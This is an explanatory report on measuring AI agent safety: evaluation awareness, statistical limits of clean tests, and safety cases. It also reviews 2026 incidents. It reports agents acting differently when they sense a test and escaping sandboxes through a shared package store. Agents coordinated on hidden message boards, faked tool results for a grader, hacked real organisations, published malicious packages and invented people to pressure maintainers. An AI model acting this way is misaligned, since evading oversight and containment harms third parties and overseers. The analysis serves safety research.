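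The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families, though for Anthropic the comparison is between an older small model and a newer large one. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, they treat the result as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, which assumes the models answered honestly.

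Recognition matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of test runs as tests but mistakes only 10% of real jobs for tests. It does harm in 2% of the runs it takes for tests and 10% of the others. The test then gives a harm rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, while the rate in real use is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%. If nothing else differs between the two settings, the error in the test is

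(a_test − a_real) × (h_recognised − h_unrecognised),

where a is the share of runs that the agent takes for tests and h is the harm rate in each kind of run. If a layer halves the harm in both kinds of run, the test still measures its risk reduction correctly, but the expected damage calculated from the test is far too low.

In an informal experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

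On the experimenter's full set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on a task from another benchmark that had exploitable flaws but no planted trap. It also seemed about as prone to overclaiming as Opus 5.5. The traps may therefore have made it look more honest than it was. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

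Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in use. Infobae's press report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI cites. They compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymised use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test.

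The likely explanation is that many models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that they should heed warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they mistook the warning for an attacker's instruction. The researchers acknowledge that the test situations only approximately matched the real ones and that six models is a small sample.

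Other evidence on the size of the problem is mixed:

- The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which documents Anthropic's tests of the model, reports that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that it gives little idea of how the choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.
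- In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested in fewer than 5% of runs under every condition. Some tests evidently arouse much less suspicion than others.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

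A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that counting remarks about being tested may be unreliable. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of each of six open models. The models represented the difference internally, whether or not they mentioned it.

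### Designs that help

A held-out set of harmful actions, preferably from people who didn't build the layer, is a good start. Once developers use the set to patch their rules, it is no longer held out, so they need a new one for each round of changes. Princeton's researchers also recommend tests that can generate variations, for example by renaming fields, reordering a tool's responses or introducing faults. A rule or agent that had only adapted to the original wording would do worse on these.

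The easiest safeguard against model changes is to log which model answered every call, as Yang advises, along with the instructions and batch size. Researchers at Princeton recommend repeating tests at regular intervals to catch unnoticed deterioration. A developer could rerun the same few hundred labelled actions each week and investigate any jump in misses or false alarms before trusting the older figures.

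Alotaibi and Ahmed, like Yang, recommend testing the complete stack and reporting the attacker, target model and stack with every result. Their guard did much worse against one attacker than against another, so a developer should test with at least two attackers that work differently.

Real traffic gives the most realistic test of how often a defence layer raises false alarms. A developer can run a new layer on copies of an agent's actions without letting it block any, then have people check what it would have blocked. Misses are harder to measure this way, because harmful actions are rare and someone has to find the ones the layer overlooked.

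Testing a new model by replaying real conversations is less artificial than using invented tasks. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model may still notice inconsistencies in its tools' simulated responses. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages of a conversation, how much it looked like a test still depended on which company's model had written the original. They advise using real conversations from the same model family as the model being tested, and publishing how easily models can tell that each benchmark is a test alongside its safety results.

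OpenAI also uses auditing agents, which get a large computing budget to search for failures. They have caught models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked them. This kind of search can uncover failures that a fixed test would miss, but because the auditors deliberately look for failures, their findings don't show how often those failures occur in ordinary use. To estimate that, a developer can measure the same behaviour in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and calculate how much the two rates differ. This works only for failures common enough to measure in both.

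## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

A coding agent that completes 300 test jobs without deleting a shared branch might still delete one every few hundred jobs. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and this limit depends mainly on the number of runs.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails in a share p of its jobs and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

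(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% at 95% confidence. An agent with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on how likely low rates seemed before the test.

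| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Small tests usually miss rare failures. An agent that deletes a shared branch once in 10,000 jobs has a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-job test, but would delete about 100 branches in a million jobs.

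The failure rate worth ruling out depends on how much damage a failure does. If an owner accepts an expected damage of €1 per job, they can tolerate a failure that costs €10,000 once in 10,000 jobs, and 30,000 clean runs are enough to show that it happens no more often than that. For a failure that costs €1 million, the owner needs three million clean runs.

When a test does find failures, similar reasoning gives a lower and an upper limit. The judge in Claude Code's auto mode missed about nine of 52 overeager actions, or 17%. A true miss rate of 8% would produce nine or more misses about 2.5% of the time, and a true rate of 30% would produce nine or fewer about as rarely. The 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. If every block permanently prevented the harm, the judge might cut the risk of such actions by a factor of anywhere from three to 12. Halving the width of the interval would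 require testing about four times as many actions.

### 720 attempts or 72 scenarios?

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection attacks. The company wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, and ran each one ten times against each model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

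If the attempts are independent, the rule of three puts the attack success rate below 3/720, or 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario use the same trick on the same model. If they always end the same way, nine of the ten add nothing, and the limit is 3/72, or about 4%. Statisticians call such repeats clustered, and estimate how many independent runs they are worth with

effective number of runs = n/(1 + (m − 1)r),

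where n is the total number of runs, m the number of runs per scenario, and r the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

| Correlation between repeats | Effective number of runs | Upper limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 257 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

A test with no successes can't show which row applies. Results from the same scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could help, because 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded when the model ran in Codex's automatic-review mode. Repeats are strongly correlated if all 42 successes came from five scenarios, and nearly independent if they came from 40. Anthropic gives rates for types of task but not for individual scenarios, so the cautious figure is 4%, which holds for any correlation between repeats.

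The test also gives little information about the effect of auto mode itself, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models rarely succeeded even without it. With all permission checks switched off, the average success rate was 0.09%, which fits two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Two successes without auto mode and none with it could easily be chance, since both would occur without it a quarter of the time even if auto mode had no effect. The effect of Codex's automatic review is easier to measure, because 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access. The review cut that rate by a factor of about 3.3.

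Even the 4% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that the test didn't include. An attacker can tune an attack on the model in use. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that by late August the security researcher Johann Rehberger had an attack that beat auto mode in most of a handful of runs. His result is consistent with the earlier test because he searched for an attack that worked, and a limit on the average success rate can't rule out individual attacks that nearly always succeed.

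### Multiplying to save on testing

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure. Multiplying the miss rates of separate layers requires far fewer tests, but it is valid only if the layers miss independently. Suppose a developer tests two layers on 300 harmful actions each, finds no misses, and concludes that each layer misses at most 1%. Their joint miss rate would be at most 1 in 10,000 if the misses were independent, but a correlation of just 0.1 would raise that limit to about 1 in 900.

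Showing that the correlation is small enough to ignore would still take a long test. At these miss rates, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate to 2 in 10,000. Evidence about a correlation this small comes from counting the actions that both layers miss. Ruling out a joint rate above 2 in 10,000 takes 15,000 harmful actions with no joint misses, half as many as in the test this shortcut was meant to replace. Yang's study of rules and judges, one of the larger ones, used 560 harmful actions. A stack that missed none of them could still have a joint miss rate of up to 0.5%.

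Another multiplication is safe. The rate at which harm gets through is

harm rate = base rate × joint miss rate,

and this needs no assumption of independence, because the joint miss rate already covers the whole stack. If an agent attempts nothing harmful in 300 jobs and the assembled stack misses none of 300 harmful actions, each rate is below 1% and their product is below 1 in 10,000. Six hundred runs have replaced 30,000, at the price of somewhat lower confidence (at least 90%, because either limit could be wrong).

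The saving holds only if the 300 harmful actions resemble those the agent would attempt on its own. If the agent has attempted none, the tester has no examples to copy. The calculation also assumes at most one harmful attempt per job, but an agent can reword a blocked command and try again.

### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

The US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite as an example of how safety-critical industries treat severe failures. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

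Butler and Finelli examined ways to shorten such a test for life-critical software and rejected them. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how the time between failures grows as programmers remove bugs, but near the target rate that time is too long to observe. Combining several less reliable versions of the software doesn't help either, because at such low failure rates no test can confirm that the versions fail independently.

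Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), partly by asking what a clean record should lead us to expect next. For separate jobs, the argument goes like this. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, then after n clean jobs the chance that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 10,000 clean jobs, there is about a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will be clean too, but only a 1% chance that the next million will be. Anyone who is confident about the next million must already have been confident before the test. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other grounds for confidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that combining several kinds of evidence justifies claims of higher reliability, but not as high as the most critical systems require.

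Most agents don't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. A coding agent whose worst mistake costs €10,000 may be good enough if it fails once in 10,000 jobs, and a large developer can afford the 30,000 short runs needed to test for that rate, using parallel copies. A widely used agent also completes far more jobs in service than in any test. Those jobs can eventually support stronger claims, but only if someone notices the failures, which users will already have suffered. The count has to start again when the model is replaced.

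A different way around the limit is to use a layer simple enough that it may have no holes at all. Suppose an LLM judge misses 10% of attempts to leak a password, and the agent also works in a sandbox with no network connection. After inspecting the sandbox, engineers put the probability that it has any hole at 1%. In the worst case, a flawed sandbox lets through everything the judge misses, so the probability that a given attempt succeeds is at most

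0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%.

This reasoning doesn't assume that the holes in the two layers are in different places. But the 1% is the engineers' judgement about one particular sandbox, and if that sandbox does have a hole, up to one leak attempt in ten will succeed for as long as the hole stays open. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a second LLM judge, because nobody would seriously claim that such a judge might be perfect.

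### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three treats every clean run alike, although a model may have come much closer to failing in some than in others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this difference by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of one in a million even if the model refuses it every time someone tries it.

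At large scale, much of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst one will be. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

For many distributions, extreme value theory (the mathematics of maxima) implies that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises through the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to queries too rare to have appeared there.

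An invented example shows the effect. In a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, as the queries became ten times rarer. A straight line in the scores means that it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten:

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability |
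|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

A developer who had asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure. But among 100,000 queries, the worst would probably cause a failure within 100 attempts about 80% of the time.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that Claude models would answer with a particular harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they then forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude,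 or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were much further off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest, underestimated it in 72%.

They also tested the forecasting method on behaviour closer to an agent's. A model received 100,000 instructions, each assigning it a role such as medical or sales assistant, and answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the bad option the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

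These forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. Attackers who adapt break this assumption, as do users who start using the model for new tasks. Jones and colleagues did not test either case, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. The ten highest scores can also vary considerably between test sets.

Testing agents is also difficult because it takes so many runs. A computer can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence in one pass through the model, but for a trajectory of 40 actions, a tester would have to repeat each job many times and count the failures. Running 1,000 jobs 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, more than the rule of three requires for a limit of 1 in 10,000, and would still mostly miss elicitation probabilities below about 1%. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping queries that are clearly not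 among the worst. They also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, as a measure of how close it is to misbehaving.

### How bad are the failures?

The limits so far count failures without regard to the damage. Rabanser and colleagues score the two separately. An LLM judge reads the record of each run and looks for violations of set rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation. The compliance score is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score covers only the tasks with one. Each gets a weight for its worst violation (0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), and the score is one minus the average weight. Together they give

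safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score),

which is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity.

Rabanser and colleagues attribute this formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who had warned against reducing risk to such a product. As they warned, the formula can give frequent minor violations and rare severe ones the same score. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of its tasks. On this scale, a high-severity violation is only four times as bad as a low-severity one, but a wiped customer database can cost thousands of times as much as a misfiled note.

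Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of consistency, predictability and robustness, and causes a catastrophe in one task in 100. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85. They treat safety as a separate constraint, so good scores elsewhere can't offset a poor safety score. Princeton's *Methodology* page gives a different reason, that safety is about broken rules and not how well the agent does its task.

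On the airline tasks in τ-bench, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation for all models. But each agent attempted only 26 tasks, five times each. Even if an agent had no high-severity violations, the upper limit on their true rate would be about 2.3% if all 130 runs were independent, and 11% if only the 26 tasks were independent of each other. An airline that handles thousands of requests a day would need a far larger test before concluding that high-severity violations are rare.

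### Safety cases

A test with no failures, a measured miss rate and an inspected sandbox support different parts of a claim that an agent is safe enough. A safety case combines such evidence in a written argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems use it to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or release.

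Long (2026) writes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then specify the conditions in which it will operate. Their arguments usually cover intended use and leave out deliberate attacks.

For a coding agent, the top claim might be that it destroys shared data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cleanup jobs. Beneath it would come the claims that support it:

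- The agent attempts a destructive action in fewer than 1% of jobs, based on 300 clean runs without the layers.
- The assembled stack misses fewer than 1% of such actions, based on 300 trials without a miss.
- The test jobs and actions resemble those in real use.
- The model and the layers are the versions that the developer tested.

A reviewer can see from this layout that the third claim is the most likely to fail, because the two numerical claims follow from the rule of three. If the agent can tell when it is being tested, or users give it new kinds of jobs, those numbers no longer apply. An argument about prompt injection would also have to cover deliberate attacks, for which no fixed set of trials gives a reliable failure rate.

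In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for a requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Training matters as well as release because models already act through tools while they train. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since new abilities emerge as models improve.

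According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the safety case documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. A colleague of the person who wrote the case then writes a dissenting report on its flaws, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. These rules guard against a careless argument, but they don't set a maximum failure rate for the model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and judged at each stage whether its combined layers of defence were sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

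In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases will stop a dangerous model. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In his view, reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and companies could get approval without changing what they do. Long, who studies among safety engineers at the University of York, also thinks that their methods run into unsolved scientific problems when applied to highly capable AI.

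The objection is weaker for the cleanup agent, because its worst outcome is known and a tester can count deleted branches. It is much stronger for a model that might behave well only during tests, because such a model could pass all 30,000 runs and the limit given by the rule of three still wouldn't apply in use.

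## What do real incidents reveal about the two measures?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had attacked real systems outside the test. These incidents show whether anyone had foreseen the failures, which layers were in place and whether one cause defeated several of them. They can't be used to estimate how often a coding agent misbehaves at work, because all three organisations were measuring how well the agents could hack and had switched off some of the layers that protect ordinary users.

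### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the others. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of these agents used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

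In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the benchmark was scored. The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden strings, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for not using the intended weakness. OpenAI had no such grader, so the agents were trying to get past a defensive layer that did not exist.

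### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI's report includes a record of earlier events, nearly all involving Artifactory, the internal store from which agents install software packages:

- On 8 May, an agent with a task it could not complete offline tried to reach the internet through the store and failed.
- On 12 May, an agent left a message there for other agents.
- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the store. Around then, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.
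- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the store, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store and began a new message board.

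Whether the breach would count towards a surprise rate depends on whose list of failure modes is used. Six weeks earlier, some employees had seen agents use the store to communicate and get online. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the importance of the messages, so they could not plan for agents that worked together.

Another warning sign was that agents mostly discussed tasks no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark (198 of 898 tasks) but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join in.

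Predicting that every agent with an unsolved task would use the board would still raise many false alarms. If the agents were spread evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 had an unsolved one, but only about 1,200 used the board. OpenAI also found the pattern afterwards, so nobody has tested it as a forecast. The pattern is most useful for setting tasks, since a tester can remove the impossible ones or tell agents when to give up.

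### One service, several layers

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet and apart from one another. Both forms of isolation depended on the package store, because every agent could use it and it could fetch material from outside. The network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to connect on 9 July, but that agent then got out through the store. This is a common-cause failure, the kind the beta factor describes.

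Before the breach, OpenAI had closed the known flaws in the store and stopped giving new agents a shared login. Agents found another way out less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. OpenAI has since removed the store from this environment, which addresses the flaws' common cause instead of fixing one more flaw.

OpenAI had already removed other layers of defence so that the test would measure the models' full ability. It ran the models without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, the standing instructions its products use, or the automatic review of risky actions in Codex. This single decision removed three layers that a diagram of the stack might show as independent.

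OpenAI later tested some of the missing layers. In new ExploitGym runs, adding the instructions and software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These experiments were a form of ablation, and OpenAI calls them preliminary. OpenAI also showed records of the incident to the automatic reviewer, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This evidence is weaker because agents in a recording can't respond to a block, and the real agents had spent days looking for ways around obstacles.

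OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That might have been enough time to prevent it, but staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, which were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI, but they think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

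### Seven hundred agents, one event

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% of them took part. If each agent independently had a 3.5% chance of attacking, a test with 100 agents would have a 97% chance of at least one attack.

The agents did not act independently. At first, about a fifth of those on the board were working on Hugging Face. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined. 700 agents with a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent runs, according to the formula for clustered runs.

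Testing one agent at a time would have missed much of this risk. Agents on the board shared passwords and tools, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. When the isolation between them failed, the base rate of harmful actions also rose, so every other layer had more of these actions to stop.

The records are not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, apparently all from small trials by agents trying to deceive an imagined grader. That finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. There was also too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

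### A connection left open

The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that the agents had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it was using, had left the connection open. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

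Anthropic had left its classifiers off, which it considers safe only if the test is properly contained. Containment was therefore the only layer of protection, and neither company had checked it carefully enough. Nobody monitored the runs as they happened or stated in the prompts which systems were off limits.

A contractor's mistake can affect several customers. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has described other incidents, involving AISI and Irregular, as separate from the Hugging Face breach. That description does not establish whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents with Irregular shared a fault.

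In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, which happened in January during a test by the same contractor. It attributed the agents' behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both, so a list with broad categories would have included these failures. But its pre-release tests had not revealed anything this severe, and none had combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a hacking task that had no permitted solution. If a list entry counts only when it comes with a test that would have revealed the problem, the incidents were surprises.

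The assessment also shows that one run reveals little about an agent. In one incident, a research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. Anthropic first took this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

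Anthropic then tested several defence layers on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers of a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and the judge from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. The judge's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

A new monitor that reads the agent's reasoning missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model had reasoned that the internet it could reach was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. The same reasoning had already overridden the model's safety training, so it defeated two layers of defence.

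### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

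Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and other models took none in 44 runs. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, because most were part of one agent's sustained effort. The ten runs were not independent either, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

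The overall rate, 10 out of 122 or 8.2%, measures the agents without classifiers. Risk reduction is the rate without a layer divided by the rate with it, and AISI has no figure for the rate with classifiers. To get one, it would need to do runs with the classifiers on and keep the models, tasks, prompts and internet access the same. If one of 122 such runs contained an unsanctioned action, the risk reduction would be a factor of ten.

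Even in matched runs, the classifiers might also stop the agent from attempting the permitted hacking, so AISI would have to count completed tasks as well. The sample is also small, so a fall from ten runs to five could easily be chance.

A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, describes simulated tests by outside evaluators in which the model attempted such attacks and created fake identities. Sometimes it asked for permission and carried on although no human had given it.

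OpenAI's *Safety overview* is more favourable to Astra than the independent tests are. It finds Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. The two findings can both be true because the tests set different kinds of task. But Socket, a security company, objects that OpenAI left the independent results out of its launch announcement.

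The incidents at all three organisations had some conditions in common:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Blocked, except through a flaw in the package store | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Obstacles to an honest solution | No model had ever solved 22% of the tasks | Agents struggled to reach the intended target in at least two incidents | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
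| How the attacks came to light | Hugging Face announced a breach, which OpenAI later traced to its agents | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts | AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic |

The most promising warning sign here is a task with no apparent honest solution, but AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

### What the counts leave out

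Adding up these incidents would not give a failure rate, because the organisations counted different things:

| | Incidents | Agents or runs involved | Runs at risk or reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | About 700 | Tens of thousands |
| Anthropic, first review | 3 | 6 | 141,006 |
| Anthropic, after wider search | 4 | 7 | About 481 million |
| AISI | 1 | 10 | 122 |

Anthropic's first review gives an incident rate of one run in 23,500, and its wider search gives one in 69 million. The second rate is lower because the wider search covered many kinds of run in which an agent had little opportunity to attack anything, not because the agents became safer. Estimating the risk in a misconfigured test would require the number of runs that had both an open connection and a target the agent couldn't reach, and estimating the risk per action would require the number of actions in those runs.

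The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them and who reports them:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed.

The number of reported incidents can rise while the actual number falls. Suppose 40 incidents happen in one year, and developers notice half of them and disclose half of those. The public hears of ten. If 20 happen the next year and developers notice and disclose them all, the public hears of 20. The share of incidents noticed may well be low. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic's own first search missed an incident.

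### Near misses

A layer's successes mostly go unreported. Suppose a developer discloses three breaches that its sandbox failed to prevent. If the sandbox stopped three other attempts, its miss rate is 50%, but if it stopped 297, its miss rate is 1%. Readers can't tell which rate is right from the breaches alone. OpenAI's failed escape attempt of 8 May was a near miss that appears in the technical report only because a later attempt succeeded.

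Aviation collects reports of near misses separately from reports of accidents. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Because the reports are voluntary, they are more useful for finding new hazards than for measuring how common those hazards are. Accident rates come from mandatory reports combined with records of flights and hours flown. Agent developers could likewise publish blocked attempts alongside the number of runs or tool calls.

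OpenAI is writing rules for when staff must escalate a problem, and these will cover both attempted and successful boundary crossings. That should produce a record of near misses inside the company, but outsiders could use it only if OpenAI published it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants investigators to establish, including which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies address the cause. Without knowing which safeguards were active, nobody can tell whether a layer failed or was switched off.

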